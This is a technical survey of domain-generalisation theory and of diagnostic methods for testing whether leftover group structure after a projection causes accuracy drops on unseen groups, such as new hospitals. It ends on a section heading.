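The example is a small case of a model from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the label y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. Two sets of hidden features then follow normal distributions:

- invariant features, with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every group;
- d_s group-specific features, with mean y·μ_g and variance σ_g², which can differ from group to group.

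The model's input is a function of all these features together. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each group to isolate the effect of the number of groups.

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), a training method that looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training group, in the hope that only invariant features meet this condition. Suppose the observations are a linear function of the hidden features, d_s of which are group-specific. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, IRM then works if the number of training groups K is greater than d_s. With d_s groups or fewer, a solution that uses d_s + 1 − K group-specific dimensions also meets the condition and has a lower training error than the invariant solution, so IRM will return it instead.

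That count, d_s + 1 − K, equals the number of surviving directions in the span argument. With 30 group-specific features and 10 training groups, 21 dimensions remain. In the worked example, d_s is 2 and there are two training groups, so one dimension remains, which is the second group-specific feature. The proof for K = d_s constructs such a feature, on which the same classifier is best for every training group.

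Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a classifier using only group-specific features can have lower error on the training groups than the best invariant classifier, if those features are strongly enough related to the label there. In that case, a classifier can have low training error without having found the invariant features.

The training groups must also differ from each other, however many there are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a closely related linear model and also find that exposing every group-specific direction in general requires d_s + 1 groups. Their γ, which is unrelated to the one in the formula for surviving shares, is the largest difference between groups on any one group-specific feature. If the groups differ by a comparable amount in every direction, the number of examples needed from each group grows in proportion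 to 1/γ², so groups that are half as different need four times as much data.

Zhou and colleagues illustrated this on artificial data with 4 groups and 20 features, 4 of them invariant. At γ = 0.1, the method picked out 20% of the invariant features, no better than chance. At γ = 0.6, it found all of them. The general argument calls for 17 groups, but 4 were enough here because each feature was either invariant or group-specific, so the method could check features one at a time. Directions in a learned representation need not line up with its individual entries.

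### Recovering the invariant features

IRM is also hard to optimise, since its training can stop at a poor solution. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, avoid this by computing the projection directly. Their first algorithm, *ISR-Mean*, has four steps:

1. Average the representations of one class, say tumour, within each training group.
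2. Compute the covariance matrix of these averages and its eigenvectors.
3. Keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of zero, which are the directions along which the averages do not differ, and delete the rest.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the projected data from all the groups.

This is close to NAP applied to a single class. Under Rosenfeld's linear model with unlimited data, Wang and colleagues prove that it recovers exactly the invariant features from d_s + 1 groups if no group's mean is a weighted combination of the others' with weights that sum to one. With fewer groups, too many eigenvalues are zero. In the worked example with only A and B, the invariant feature and the second group-specific feature both have an eigenvalue of zero. An algorithm set to keep one direction can't distinguish between them and could keep the group-specific one.

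The second algorithm, *ISR-Cov*, needs only two groups because it uses variances instead of means. It computes the covariance matrix of the tumour patches in each group and subtracts one matrix from the other. The invariant features have the same variance in both groups, so they cancel. Each group-specific feature contributes σ_1² − σ_2², the difference between its variances in the two groups. The eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues therefore span all the group-specific directions, and ISR-Cov removes them.

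ISR-Cov needs fewer groups because of a strong extra assumption in Rosenfeld's model, that all the group-specific features in a group share a single variance. If that variance differs between two groups, it differs along every group-specific direction, including those where the means are identical. In the worked example, every variance is 1 and the covariance matrices are equal, so ISR-Cov finds neither group-specific feature. If those features had a variance of 2 in group B, ISR-Cov would find both without group C.

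It's not obvious why a real change of scanner would increase the variance along every direction in which hospitals might ever differ. Even if it did, ISR-Cov becomes fragile when the two variances are close, according to Wang and colleagues, because sampling noise makes it hard to tell zero eigenvalues from small ones. They make it more robust by combining results from several pairs of groups.

The experiments on artificial data fit the theory. With five invariant and five group-specific features and 10,000 examples per group, ISR-Mean reliably matched the ideal classifier once there were more than five training groups. ISR-Cov needed only two groups when the variances differed. Both algorithms also helped on real datasets. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from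 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and to 82.5% with ISR-Cov. But the training data included every combination, so this was not a test on unseen groups.

### Using several classes

Most tasks have more than two classes, and each class can provide its own set of differences between groups. In the binary model above, the second class adds nothing because its means are mirror images of the first's. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) drops this symmetry, so K groups with k classes can supply up to k(K − 1) directions. Its extension of ISR-Mean finds the top K − 1 directions within each class, combines them, and removes the space they span. This method needs d_s/k + 1 groups, rounded up. With 30 group-specific features, it needs 16 groups for two classes and 4 for ten classes.

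Extra classes help only if the groups affect different classes in different ways. Wang and colleagues assume that the group-specific means for different classes and groups span as many dimensions as possible. An offset shared by all classes violates this assumption. If a scanner tints all tissue purple, for example, every class shifts in the same direction, so ten classes reveal only that one direction. For such offsets, the limit remains K − 1.

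### Matching a few groups at a time

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, also use covariances, under a less restrictive assumption than ISR-Cov's. They let the covariance matrix of the group-specific features take any shape in each group, as long as it includes some random variation. Their algorithm divides the training groups into small batches and works through them:

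1. Take the first batch and find the largest set of directions along which the groups in that batch have matching covariances, within each class.
2. Project the data onto those directions.
3. Repeat with the next batch, starting from the projected data, until only the known number of invariant dimensions is left.
4. Train a linear classifier on the result.

Invariant features match in every batch, so they always remain. Some group-specific directions may match by coincidence in one batch, but they are unlikely to match again in a new one. Each round roughly halves the number of group-specific dimensions that remain. For example, five rounds reduce 32 dimensions to 1, and a sixth removes the last. The number of groups needed therefore grows with the logarithm of d_s, although each round needs several groups.

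Chen and colleagues prove that neither IRM nor ordinary training gets the same benefit from the random covariances. With d_s groups or fewer, IRM can still settle on a group-specific feature. Ordinary training can be wrong at least half the time on test groups whose group-specific means have the opposite sign, as in the worked example. In an experiment with 3 invariant and 32 group-specific features, their algorithm had the highest test accuracy for a given number of training groups, which ranged from 3 to 15.

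Chen and colleagues mention an even simpler algorithm that would need only a constant number of groups under their assumptions. They don't recommend it because it is "extremely brittle" and depends on the data following the model exactly. The same concern applies, to a lesser extent, to all these ways of using fewer groups. Each relies on an assumption about how groups differ instead of data from more groups, and data from a few training groups can hardly confirm that the assumption will hold for the next one.

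### Groups described by known attributes

The assumption is easier to judge when we know what makes the groups different. Suppose that a hospital's offset is the sum of one term for its scanner and another for its stain. There are three training hospitals: one with scanner 1 and stain A, one with scanner 1 and stain B, and one with scanner 2 and stain A. A new hospital has scanner 2 and stain B. Its offset is

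b_2B = b_1B + b_2A − b_1A

The new hospital's offset therefore lies in the plane that the training offsets span, and a projection that deletes this plane removes it. No training hospital had this combination of stain and scanner, but each appeared in at least one of them. If stain B looked different under scanner 2 than under scanner 1, the separate stain and scanner effects would no longer add up exactly to the new offset, and the projection could leave the difference in place.

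Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for much more general data in *Compositional Risk Minimization*. They assume that the logarithm of an image's probability is a sum of terms, one for each attribute, plus a constant that depends on the combination of attribute values. The terms can be complicated functions of the image, so groups can differ by far more than a shift in the mean. They describe each group by a list of zeros and ones that marks its value on each attribute. The *discrete affine hull* of the training groups contains every group whose list is a weighted sum of the training groups' lists, with weights that sum to one. The weights can be negative, as in the scanner example.

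Mahajan and colleagues' method, *compositional risk minimization* (CRM), trains a classifier to predict all the attributes together, including the label, without deleting anything. The classifier has one score for each attribute value and a correction for each training combination. CRM then calculates the corrections for unseen combinations from the training data and, by default, treats all combinations as equally likely. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained classifier is optimal for any new combination in the affine hull, if the assumed distribution is right and the classifier is given the frequency of each combination in the test data.

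They also prove that extrapolation beyond the hull is impossible in general. If the training photographs show only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the hull contains only those two combinations, and there is no way to separate the effect of the bird from that of the background using this data. Adding landbirds on water extends the hull to include waterbirds on land, the only combination still missing. A new attribute value, such as a third scanner, is always outside the hull.

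When attributes combine in this way, a few training groups can cover many others. Five attributes with ten possible values each make 100,000 combinations, but their lists differ along only 5 × 9 = 45 independent directions, so 46 well-chosen groups are enough. If the groups are chosen at random, a formula from Mahajan and colleagues gives about 1,460, or 1.5% of the combinations, for a 90% chance of covering everything. The formula applies only when each attribute has enough possible values, and ten may be too few.

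The tests of CRM removed one combination at a time from the training and validation data but kept it in the test data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the choices of missing combination, was 43.0% for ordinary training and 78.7% for CRM. A simpler method that only adjusts the classifier's scores for the frequencies of the training groups reached 77.3%, so most of the gain did not require CRM. CRM's advantage was clearer on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise hair colour and the second attribute is gender. It scored 81.8% there, against 67.8% for the next-best method. On NICO++, which has 360 combinations, CRM reached 40.3% compared with 35.3% for ordinary training, a small gain given the variation between runs. The additive assumption apparently fits real images well enough to be useful, though it fits some datasets better than others.

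### What the linear theory leaves out

Most of these results describe what is possible with unlimited data and a known number of invariant features. They also assume that a new group differs from the training groups only along the same r directions. The surviving share is zero for 31 groups and r = 30 only under this assumption, since an offset in a thirty-first direction would survive in full. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the usual condition of "sufficient and diverse training domains" impractical and therefore a weak guarantee for methods that depend on it.

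Even when the training groups contain enough information, an algorithm may not be able to extract it in a reasonable time. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search can find the invariant direction from a moderate amount of data but, if an unproven assumption about computational hardness holds, no fast algorithm can. On artificial data designed to be difficult, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. These are worst cases, and Zhou and colleagues also list several kinds of structure that make the problem easy.

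*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a more general way to count the groups needed, without assuming linearity. It treats groups as random draws from a family and studies how many a learner must see to do reasonably well on the whole family. The answer depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, which plays the role that the number of directions plays in the linear theory. The new group must still come from the same family.

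The most serious gap concerns nonlinear featurizers, which include all modern networks. In the linear model, each additional group rules out one more direction. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning fails when the featurizer can be any function. They construct one that outputs only invariant features for inputs near the training groups and all the features elsewhere. By their theorem, with 100 group-specific features of unit variance, such a featurizer can match the ideal one on all but about 4 in a million training examples.

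On a new group far from the training groups, a classifier that uses the projection behaves like an ordinarily trained one. With five training groups, the theorem guarantees this for about 95% of the new group's data if the group's mean is roughly 3.4 standard deviations from every training group's mean on a typical feature. If the group-specific features in the new group are associated strongly enough with the wrong label, the classifier can be wrong more than 90% of the time.

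This existence proof does not show that real training produces such featurizers, and a shift of 3.4 standard deviations on every feature is large. But it does show a limit to what any projection can do, because such a featurizer would show almost no group structure on the training groups, and a projection fitted to them would have almost nothing to delete. The group-specific features would appear in the representation only with data from the new group.

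## How can one tell whether leftover structure causes the drop?

The explanation has three parts: group structure survives the projection, it displaces the new group, and the displacement causes the errors. To test it, a researcher confirms that accuracy drops on new groups, measures the group structure that remains after the projection, removes it to see whether accuracy recovers, and checks that the leftover offset and the accuracy drop shrink together as more groups are added to the training set.

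### Step 1: establish the drop

The researcher chooses the projection's settings in a second, inner loop within the training groups. Baygin and colleagues stress that the inner loop must also keep groups apart, or it will select settings that exploit group identity. With five hospitals and ten candidate settings, the inner loop leaves out each of the four training hospitals in turn, so the whole procedure takes 5 × (4 × 10 + 1) = 205 fits. These fits take little compute if the featurizer stays fixed.

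*The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compared more than 100,000 models of electrical brain recordings and found nested designs more reliable than those without an inner loop. Without the inner loop, selection favoured larger models that had overfitted the validation data.

Settings chosen on the training groups can be poor ones for a new group. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked 15 pretrained models on blood-cell images by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights all classes equally. Linear classifiers scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the source dataset, but the models' ranking there correlated at only 0.13 to 0.38 with their ranking on the dataset that differed most from it. Part of a drop may therefore come from an unlucky choice of model.

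The uncertainty has to be computed over groups, and most studies are weakest on this point. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (Gupta and Sethi, 2026) compared ordinary training with a method that rescales features separately for each training group. The study used four image collections, each with four groups that took turns as the held-out group. The method did worse than ordinary training in all four collections, by 1.61 percentage points on average. The significance test flips the signs of the four differences in all 16 possible ways and counts the patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. When all four differences have the same sign, the all-positive and all-negative patterns both qualify, so p cannot fall below 2/16, or 0.125.

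By the same arithmetic, five hospitals can never give a p-value below 0.0625, however many patches each one supplies, while six could reach 0.031. With so few groups, reporting each group's result is more useful than reporting a narrow interval computed from patches. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, accuracy averaged 71% over 30 people but ranged from 50% to 95% between individuals.

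The new group may be harder than the training groups, so the researcher measures the drop relative to the performance of a model that saw some of the new group's data in training, as Koh and colleagues recommend.

### Step 2: measure what remains

Researchers usually measure leftover structure by training a probe to predict the training group from the projected representation. Scoring the probe on the samples used to fit the projection is uninformative, because a linear probe must be at chance on those samples. Cross-validating the probe makes this problem worse if the researcher fitted the projection to the whole dataset first.

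Suppose that along one direction that survives the projection, hospital A has patches at 1 and 3, and hospital B has patches at 0 and 4. The projection has made both hospitals' means equal to 2. Leaving out A's patch at 3 moves A's mean to 1, while B's stays at 2. The patch is then closer to B's mean, so a nearest-mean probe assigns it to B. The probe also assigns each of the other three patches to the wrong hospital when that patch is left out.

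*What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) proves that after Mean Projection on two groups, a leave-one-out nearest-mean probe never classifies a sample correctly with any margin, because removing a sample always pushes its own group's mean away from it. Making the group means exactly equal makes every sample depend on all the others.

Johansson also used INLP to delete information about whether product reviews were positive or negative from their representations. Cross-validated accuracy fell far below chance within a few rounds, and reviews tended to end up next to reviews with the opposite label. An algorithm that groups dissimilar examples together often recovered the deleted labels perfectly. The effect was strongest when the representation had many more dimensions than there were examples.

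A cross-validated probe at chance could therefore mean that nothing is left, or that real leftover structure and the artefact cancel out. Fitting the projection on one part of each group's data, then training and scoring the probe on the rest, fixes this problem. Splitting by slide or patient keeps near-identical patches from ending up on both sides of the split.

The researcher should use both linear and nonlinear probes, since linear erasure only guards against linear ones. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), a study of skin-lesion images, used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest to predict which of two datasets an embedding came from. The researcher can estimate chance performance by repeating the procedure with shuffled group labels. The labels should again be shuffled by whole slide, because patches from one slide resemble each other, and shuffling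 them individually makes the range of chance results look narrower than it is.

A high probe score is evidence that the representation contains group information, but not that this information causes the drop. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows this by appending the group label to a representation and having the classifier ignore it. A probe can then identify the group perfectly, but the predictions don't change. A similar pattern can occur in real data. In *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* (2026), a linear probe identified the recording site from every sound embedding, with balanced accuracies of 0.78 to 0.92 where chance was 0.20. The researchers expected rebalancing the training data to reduce performance most for the most site-specific embeddings. It didn't, and they rejected the hypothesis.

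Testing the second link requires measuring the held-out group's leftover offset. Sampling noise inflates the measured length of this offset, making it positive even if the true offset is zero. One way to correct for this is to split the patches in half, compute the leftover offset from each half (against separate halves of the training data), and take the dot product of the two results. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, the dot product is an unbiased estimate of the true squared length.

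The researcher should also report how far the leftover offset shifts the classifier's scores, since the offset's length alone does not show whether it does harm.

### Locating the error

Before intervening, it helps to know what kind of failure the model has. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, worked out a way to split the error on unseen groups into four parts. It uses four error rates:

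- E_train is the model's average error on the training groups.
- E_own is the lowest error on the unseen groups that any classifier of the same type could reach with the same representations.
- E_joint is the error on the unseen groups of the single classifier that does best on training and unseen groups combined.
- E_test is the model's actual error on the unseen groups.

| Component | Formula | What a large value means |
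|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | E_train | The model has not learned the task |
| Test set inseparability | E_own − E_train | The representation doesn't separate the classes in the new group |
| Training-test misalignment | E_joint − E_own | The classes are separable in the new group, but not by a classifier that also suits the old ones |
| Classifier non-invariance | E_test − E_joint | A classifier that suits all groups exists, but training did not find it |

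The components add up to E_test. Computing them requires labels from the unseen groups, so they serve as a diagnosis and not a training method. A component can be negative if the new group is easy, though Galstyan and colleagues prove that each is at least zero on average over ways of dividing the groups.

In the earlier example, an offset raises every score in the new hospital by 1, and accuracy falls from 84% to 74%. With one old hospital and one new one, underfitting is 16 points. Inseparability is zero, because a cut-off moved by 1 would do as well in the new hospital as the original does in the old one. The best shared cut-off lies halfway between these two and has an error of 19% in the new hospital, so misalignment is 3 points and non-invariance is 7. A leftover offset therefore contributes to both misalignment and non-invariance. A label that the new hospital encodes in a different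 direction also contributes to both, so the decomposition alone can't distinguish the two causes.

Galstyan and colleagues add three measures of how distinguishable the groups are. Each one is the accuracy, above chance, of the best group classifier of the same type as the label classifier:

- *training domain distinguishability* covers the training groups only;
- *training-test domain distinguishability* covers training and unseen groups together;
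- *training-test class-conditional distinguishability* covers the same groups, but separately within each class.

According to Proposition 1, if E_joint is zero and representations have the same distribution in every group, old and new, then they also have the same distribution across groups within each class. This rules out the case in which one hospital's tumour patches have the same representations as another's normal patches. According to Proposition 2, if the distributions match within each class and E_train is also zero, then E_test must be zero, because the new group contains no representations that the classifier didn't already handle correctly in the old groups.

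Both propositions assume that label rates are the same everywhere, and both require exact equality on the unseen groups. A projection fitted on training groups can't guarantee this equality, since an unseen group's offset may lie outside the span of the training groups' offsets.

The experiments tested seven training methods on two datasets, with very different results. In the version of Colored MNIST used, each group has its own random colour for each handwritten digit. All the methods, including ordinary training, made the training groups indistinguishable. The unseen groups usually stayed distinguishable, and the error on them was usually above 0.8 even though the digits within each group remained separable. Only training with an HSIC penalty of the right strength made all groups indistinguishable, seen and unseen, and the error on unseen groups then fell to 0.09, the same as on the training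 groups. A stronger penalty destroyed the representation.

This comes closest to showing that leftover group structure causes failure, though the dataset is artificial. Each digit has its own colour in each group, so the group structure depends on the class and is not a simple offset. Subtracting one mean per group would probably not have fixed the problem.

The explanation did much worse on Camelyon17, the tissue patches from five hospitals. Distinguishability did not correlate with error on unseen hospitals. For the better models, the largest component was inseparability, which means the networks had lost the information needed to recognise tumour at the new hospital, and moving that hospital's data could not have restored it.

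Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained only a linear classifier on top. The network's representations clearly differed between hospitals. Yet the error at the test hospital was 0.077, or 0.070 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), compared with 0.287 for ordinary training from scratch. Three other methods on the same frozen features had errors between 0.070 and 0.081.

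The representation with more hospital information did far better than one with less. This is strong evidence against treating a probe score as a measure of harm. It isn't evidence that hospital information helps, because the frozen network also differed in architecture and pretraining, and Galstyan and colleagues leave open whether invariance itself damaged the other representations. Only two hospitals were unseen. The estimates of the best possible classifier's error are also rough. At the validation hospital, one model had an error of 0.097, below the estimated lower bound of 0.123.

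Later studies have extended the logic of this 2022 work to pretrained models. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) taught a robot-control model a series of tasks and then changed the lighting, camera angle and other conditions. Success on earlier tasks stayed high in familiar conditions but often fell to near zero in changed ones. To find out why, they trained linear probes to predict the position of the robot's gripper or of the object it was handling. They compared three setups: training and testing in familiar conditions, training in familiar conditions and testing in changed ones, and training and testing in changed conditions.

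The transferred probe was the worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. Probes trained in the changed conditions recovered part of the lost performance, which suggests that much of the information was still there but the transferred probe no longer fitted it. Ruiz and colleagues call this misalignment. Their score, R², falls when every prediction is off by the same amount, so a constant offset could account for some of the drop. They did not test this by subtracting the offset.

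Another follow-up, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), found that accuracy on unseen groups peaked at a moderate penalty on group structure and collapsed under a strong one, even though the group probe's accuracy kept falling towards chance.

### Step 3: remove the leftover offset

Correlations between group structure and error are easy to find but hard to interpret. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) measured, every ten training steps, how poorly a held-out group's data aligned with the training groups, and found a correlation of 0.694 with the drop in accuracy (p < 10⁻⁶⁷). However, successive checkpoints of one training run are not independent, and both quantities change during training. The study's image collection also has only four groups.

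An intervention is more convincing. The researcher divides the held-out group's unlabelled data in two, again by slide, and applies the projection. One part gives an estimate of the leftover offset. After subtracting that estimate from the other part, the researcher scores the unchanged classifier there. The share of the drop that returns is

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (reference accuracy − accuracy before)

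where the reference is the model from step 1 that saw some of the group's data. This is a form of adaptation, so it serves to find the cause and not to estimate performance on an unseen group.

Lee, Gallardo and Kanan (2026), in *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading*, came close to running this test. They trained a classifier at one institution to grade tissue stained for one of three proteins, and tested it at another. They estimated the new institution's mean representation from about half of its data, without using the grades, and shifted the training representations to have that mean. For a linear classifier, this has the same effect as shifting the new data by the same amount in the opposite direction. Average macro-F1 rose from 0.566 to 0.677 with UNI, a pretrained pathology model, and from 0.530 to 0.665 with another, Virchow2. Also matching the spread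 of each feature added only about 0.01.

That is a large gain for subtracting one vector, and offsets clearly caused much of the drop in these transfers. But Lee and colleagues had not fitted a projection first, so they removed the whole offset, not just the part a projection would have left behind. Results also varied widely. One transfer improved from 0.170 to 0.522, but three of the twelve got worse, including one that fell from 0.893 to 0.823.

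A large shift in the embeddings can also have little effect on accuracy. In *NEO*, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) studied photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Under heavy noise, the cosine similarity between an image's corrupted and clean embeddings averaged −0.44. Removing the shift common to all images raised it to 0.51, and also removing each class's own shift raised it only to 0.64, so the common shift made up most of the systematic change. Yet recentring the embeddings on a batch of 64 images raised accuracy across the corruptions only from 55.6% to 59.2%.

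*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a more extreme case in language models. It trained a probe to distinguish kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on prompts that gave the model a persona. On prompts without a persona, the probe performed at chance at every layer. It performed well above chance once the features were standardised separately for each set of prompts. Standardising changes the scale of each feature as well as its mean, so the offset may not account for the whole drop.

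The main risk in recentring is that the new hospital's mix of classes may differ from that of the training data. Suppose the hospital has no offset, but only 20% of its patches contain tumour, while the training data were balanced. If tumour patches score +1 on average and normal ones −1, the hospital's mean score is −0.6. Recentring then adds 0.6 to every score, which introduces an offset and lowers accuracy from 84% to 71%.

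This happens with real data. *SPDIM* (2024), on electrical brain recordings, shows in theory that aligning groups' statistics corrects for shifts in how signals reach the sensors but hurts when label rates change too. *Rectifying Geometric Misalignment* (2026) removed examples of one class from similar recordings until it had 10% to 40% as many as the other, and recentring methods performed substantially worse. For a diagnosis, the researcher can easily avoid this problem by using labels in the part of the data that supplies the offset, averaging the two class means with equal weight, and leaving the scoring part untouched.

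The gain also needs a control, because almost any edit to a representation changes some answers. The standard control repeats the edit with the same number of random directions or, for a single offset, with shifts of the same length in random directions. This control is weak because in 1,000 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights, so the edit has nearly no effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own control, which removed a far smaller share of the signal than the subspace under study. That control was also a single random draw, so it can't show how much results vary between draws. A fairer control uses many random directions, chosen so that the data vary about as much along them as along the offset.

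Some researchers delete the offset's direction from all the data instead of subtracting the offset from the new group. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why this can fail. If a representation stores the same quantity y twice, as (y, y), deleting the first copy disables a probe that used it, but a new probe can recover y from the second copy without loss. In small sequence models, new probes restored the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. Deleting directions until no linear probe worked reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by a relative 71% and 89%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

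The same check applies after this correction. A new probe on fresh samples should no longer distinguish the held-out group from the training groups by its mean. Subtraction is better in any case because it preserves all differences within the group, whereas deletion may remove part of the label signal.

### Step 4: add training groups

If leftover structure causes the drop, better projections should make the drop smaller. As researchers add training groups one at a time, in several random orders, the leftover offset and the drop should decrease together.

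The leftover offset and the drop in accuracy need not shrink in proportion. In the running example, score shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2 lower accuracy by 3, 10 and 26 points, so removing the last half-unit of shift recovers only 3 points. Suppose that the full offset shifts scores by 2, that hospitals differ along 30 directions, and that the score shift shrinks in proportion to the length of the leftover offset. Going from 10 training hospitals to 20 should then reduce the drop from about 22 points to 14. A specific prediction like this is much easier to refute than the claim that more groups help.

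Training on more groups often improves accuracy on unseen groups. In *CRCC* (2026), accuracy on brain recordings from an unseen site rose steadily as the number of training sites increased from two to six, reaching 69.75%. But this was one held-out site, and adding groups adds samples and improves the classifier as well as the projection.

Studies that fix the amount of data give little support to the idea that more groups help by themselves. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), which used images of brain tissue, spread a fixed number of samples over one to 18 brains and found no detectable gain from adding brains. The uncertainty allowed for a change in macro-F1 of at most about 0.02 either way. Drawing more samples from the same 18 brains raised macro-F1 from 0.214 to 0.300. *REVELIO* (2025), which estimates mental workload from several kinds of sensor, also found that more sources did not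 generally help. The exception was driving data, which transfers poorly. Training on several sources instead of driving data alone raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.25 to 0.51 at equal training size. Unlike in the brain-tissue study, more data from the same sources had no consistent effect.

A cleaner design, which none of these studies used, would add groups only to the data used to fit the projection. The researcher would train the classifier on the same few hospitals throughout, but fit the projection on those hospitals plus a growing number of others. If the drop shrinks as hospitals are added, the classifier's training data can't be the reason.

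### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful extra measurement is how well the classifier ranks examples within the held-out group, because an offset leaves a linear classifier's ranking unchanged. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) depends only on this ranking. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) stresses this when criticising AUC as a measure of real decisions, but it is an advantage here. If accuracy falls but AUC within the group does not, the cut-off is wrong. If AUC also falls, an offset at the final layer can't fully explain the drop.

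The AUC must be computed within one group at a time, because pooling several hospitals mixes their offsets into the ranking and lowers the AUC even if each hospital's own ranking is perfect. An offset at an earlier layer can also change the ranking within a single hospital, because later layers are nonlinear.

Cut-offs often transfer worse than rankings. *Beyond Agreement* (2026) scored candidate names of biomedical entities, leaving out one dataset at a time. Its models ranked candidates better than simple agreement between systems did, with an AUC of about 0.85 against 0.79, but cut-offs set for 95% precision gave only 90% to 91%. In a brain-scan study, *MRI-based preoperative WHO grade prediction in meningioma*, the model found only 41% of high-grade tumours at outside hospitals, which the study suggests was partly due to the cut-off. A different cut-off, also fixed in advance, found 83%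 of them but raised many more false alarms. In REVELIO, by contrast, the AUC on unseen driving data was 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Shifting all the scores equally could not have produced this result.

A leftover offset and a change in label rates both leave the ranking intact, so the ranking can't distinguish them. If only the label rates change, the scores within each class keep their distribution, and the model detects the same share of tumours and clears the same share of normal patches as before. An offset shifts both classes' scores by the same amount. One can usually tell which has happened from a few dozen labelled patches per class, provided they come from enough different slides.

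*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) illustrates how easily a change in label rates can be confused with a shift in scores within each class. On children's chest images, a correction based on an outside estimate of how common pneumonia was raised balanced accuracy from 0.787 to 0.863. The best cut-off in hindsight gave 0.870, so the correction closed 92% of the gap. This improvement doesn't show that label rates caused the drop, because balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each class, and at a fixed cut-off a change in label rates alone doesn't affect it. The scores within the classes had probably shifted as well, and the prevalence estimate served to correct the cut-off.

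One can detect a label that is encoded differently in the new group by comparing the direction from the average normal patch to the average tumour patch in the old groups with the corresponding direction in the new group. Noise makes the estimated directions differ even when the true directions are identical. With 1,000 dimensions of unit variance, 500 patches per class and a true difference of squared length 4, two independent estimates of the same direction have an expected cosine of only about 0.5. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which compares such directions across question sets for language models, therefore uses the angle between two random halves of a single dataset as a baseline.

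*Beyond Domain-Level Adaptation* (2026) measures the same thing by taking one class's displacement in a group and subtracting the average displacement of the other classes in that group. With two classes, this removes the offset and leaves twice the change in the label signal.

The table gives the pattern that each explanation predicts on its own, for a linear classifier.

| Explanation | Recentring on a class-balanced mean | Ranking within the group | New linear classifier trained on the group's labels | Further sign |
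|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover offset | Restores accuracy | Unchanged | Does well | Both classes' scores move equally |
| Differently encoded label | Restores little | Falls, or even reverses | Does well | The direction between the classes changes by more than noise |
| Missing information | Restores little | Falls | Does poorly | A featurizer trained with the group's data does well |
| Changed label rates | Changes nothing | Unchanged | Gains only by moving the cut-off | Accuracy within each class stays the same |
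| Harder group | Restores little | Falls | Does poorly | Even a featurizer trained with the group's data does poorly |

Real drops can have several causes at once, and the credit each correction gets then depends on the order of the corrections. Recentring might recover 8 points if it comes first but only 4 after another correction. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values, which average a cause's contribution over all possible orders. Recentring would get 6 points in this example.

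*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) instead separates the part of the drop caused by new kinds of input from the part caused by a changed relation between input and label. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) does this for subgroups too. Neither method isolates the effect of a leftover offset, because both count it as a change in the inputs, the same category as a hospital having more borderline cases. The 2023 method can also only compare labels on inputs that both groups share, and there may be hardly any of these when a probe can identify the hospital with 99% accuracy, as it can with some pathology models.

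### What would refute the explanation

For a given model and set of groups, any of the following results would count heavily against a leftover offset as the main cause:

- The noise-corrected shift in scores is close to zero in the groups where accuracy drops.
- Recentring on a class-balanced mean returns no more accuracy than the control shifts do.
- The best possible cut-off for the held-out group hardly improves on the old one.
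- Fitting the projection on more groups shrinks the shift in scores, but the drop stays the same.

Each of these is a claim that some effect is absent, and a non-significant result is not enough to support it, because almost nothing is significant with only four or five groups. A better test is to choose a margin below which a difference would not matter, then check whether the effect lies within it. Gupta and Sethi did this with a margin of one percentage point. They found that giving each training group its own scale made a difference of −0.13 points compared with one shared scale, which was reliably within the margin. However, they chose the margin after seeing some of the results, and it would be better to fix it in advance.

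If recentring does not restore accuracy, that rules out only an offset as the cause. Group structure that depends on the class could still cause the drop, as it probably did on Colored MNIST. To test this, the researcher can use labels to move each class's mean to its position in the training groups. If accuracy still does not recover, differences in the class means are not the problem, and it makes more sense to look for missing information or a harder group than for a better projection.

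## How much group structure do current models keep?
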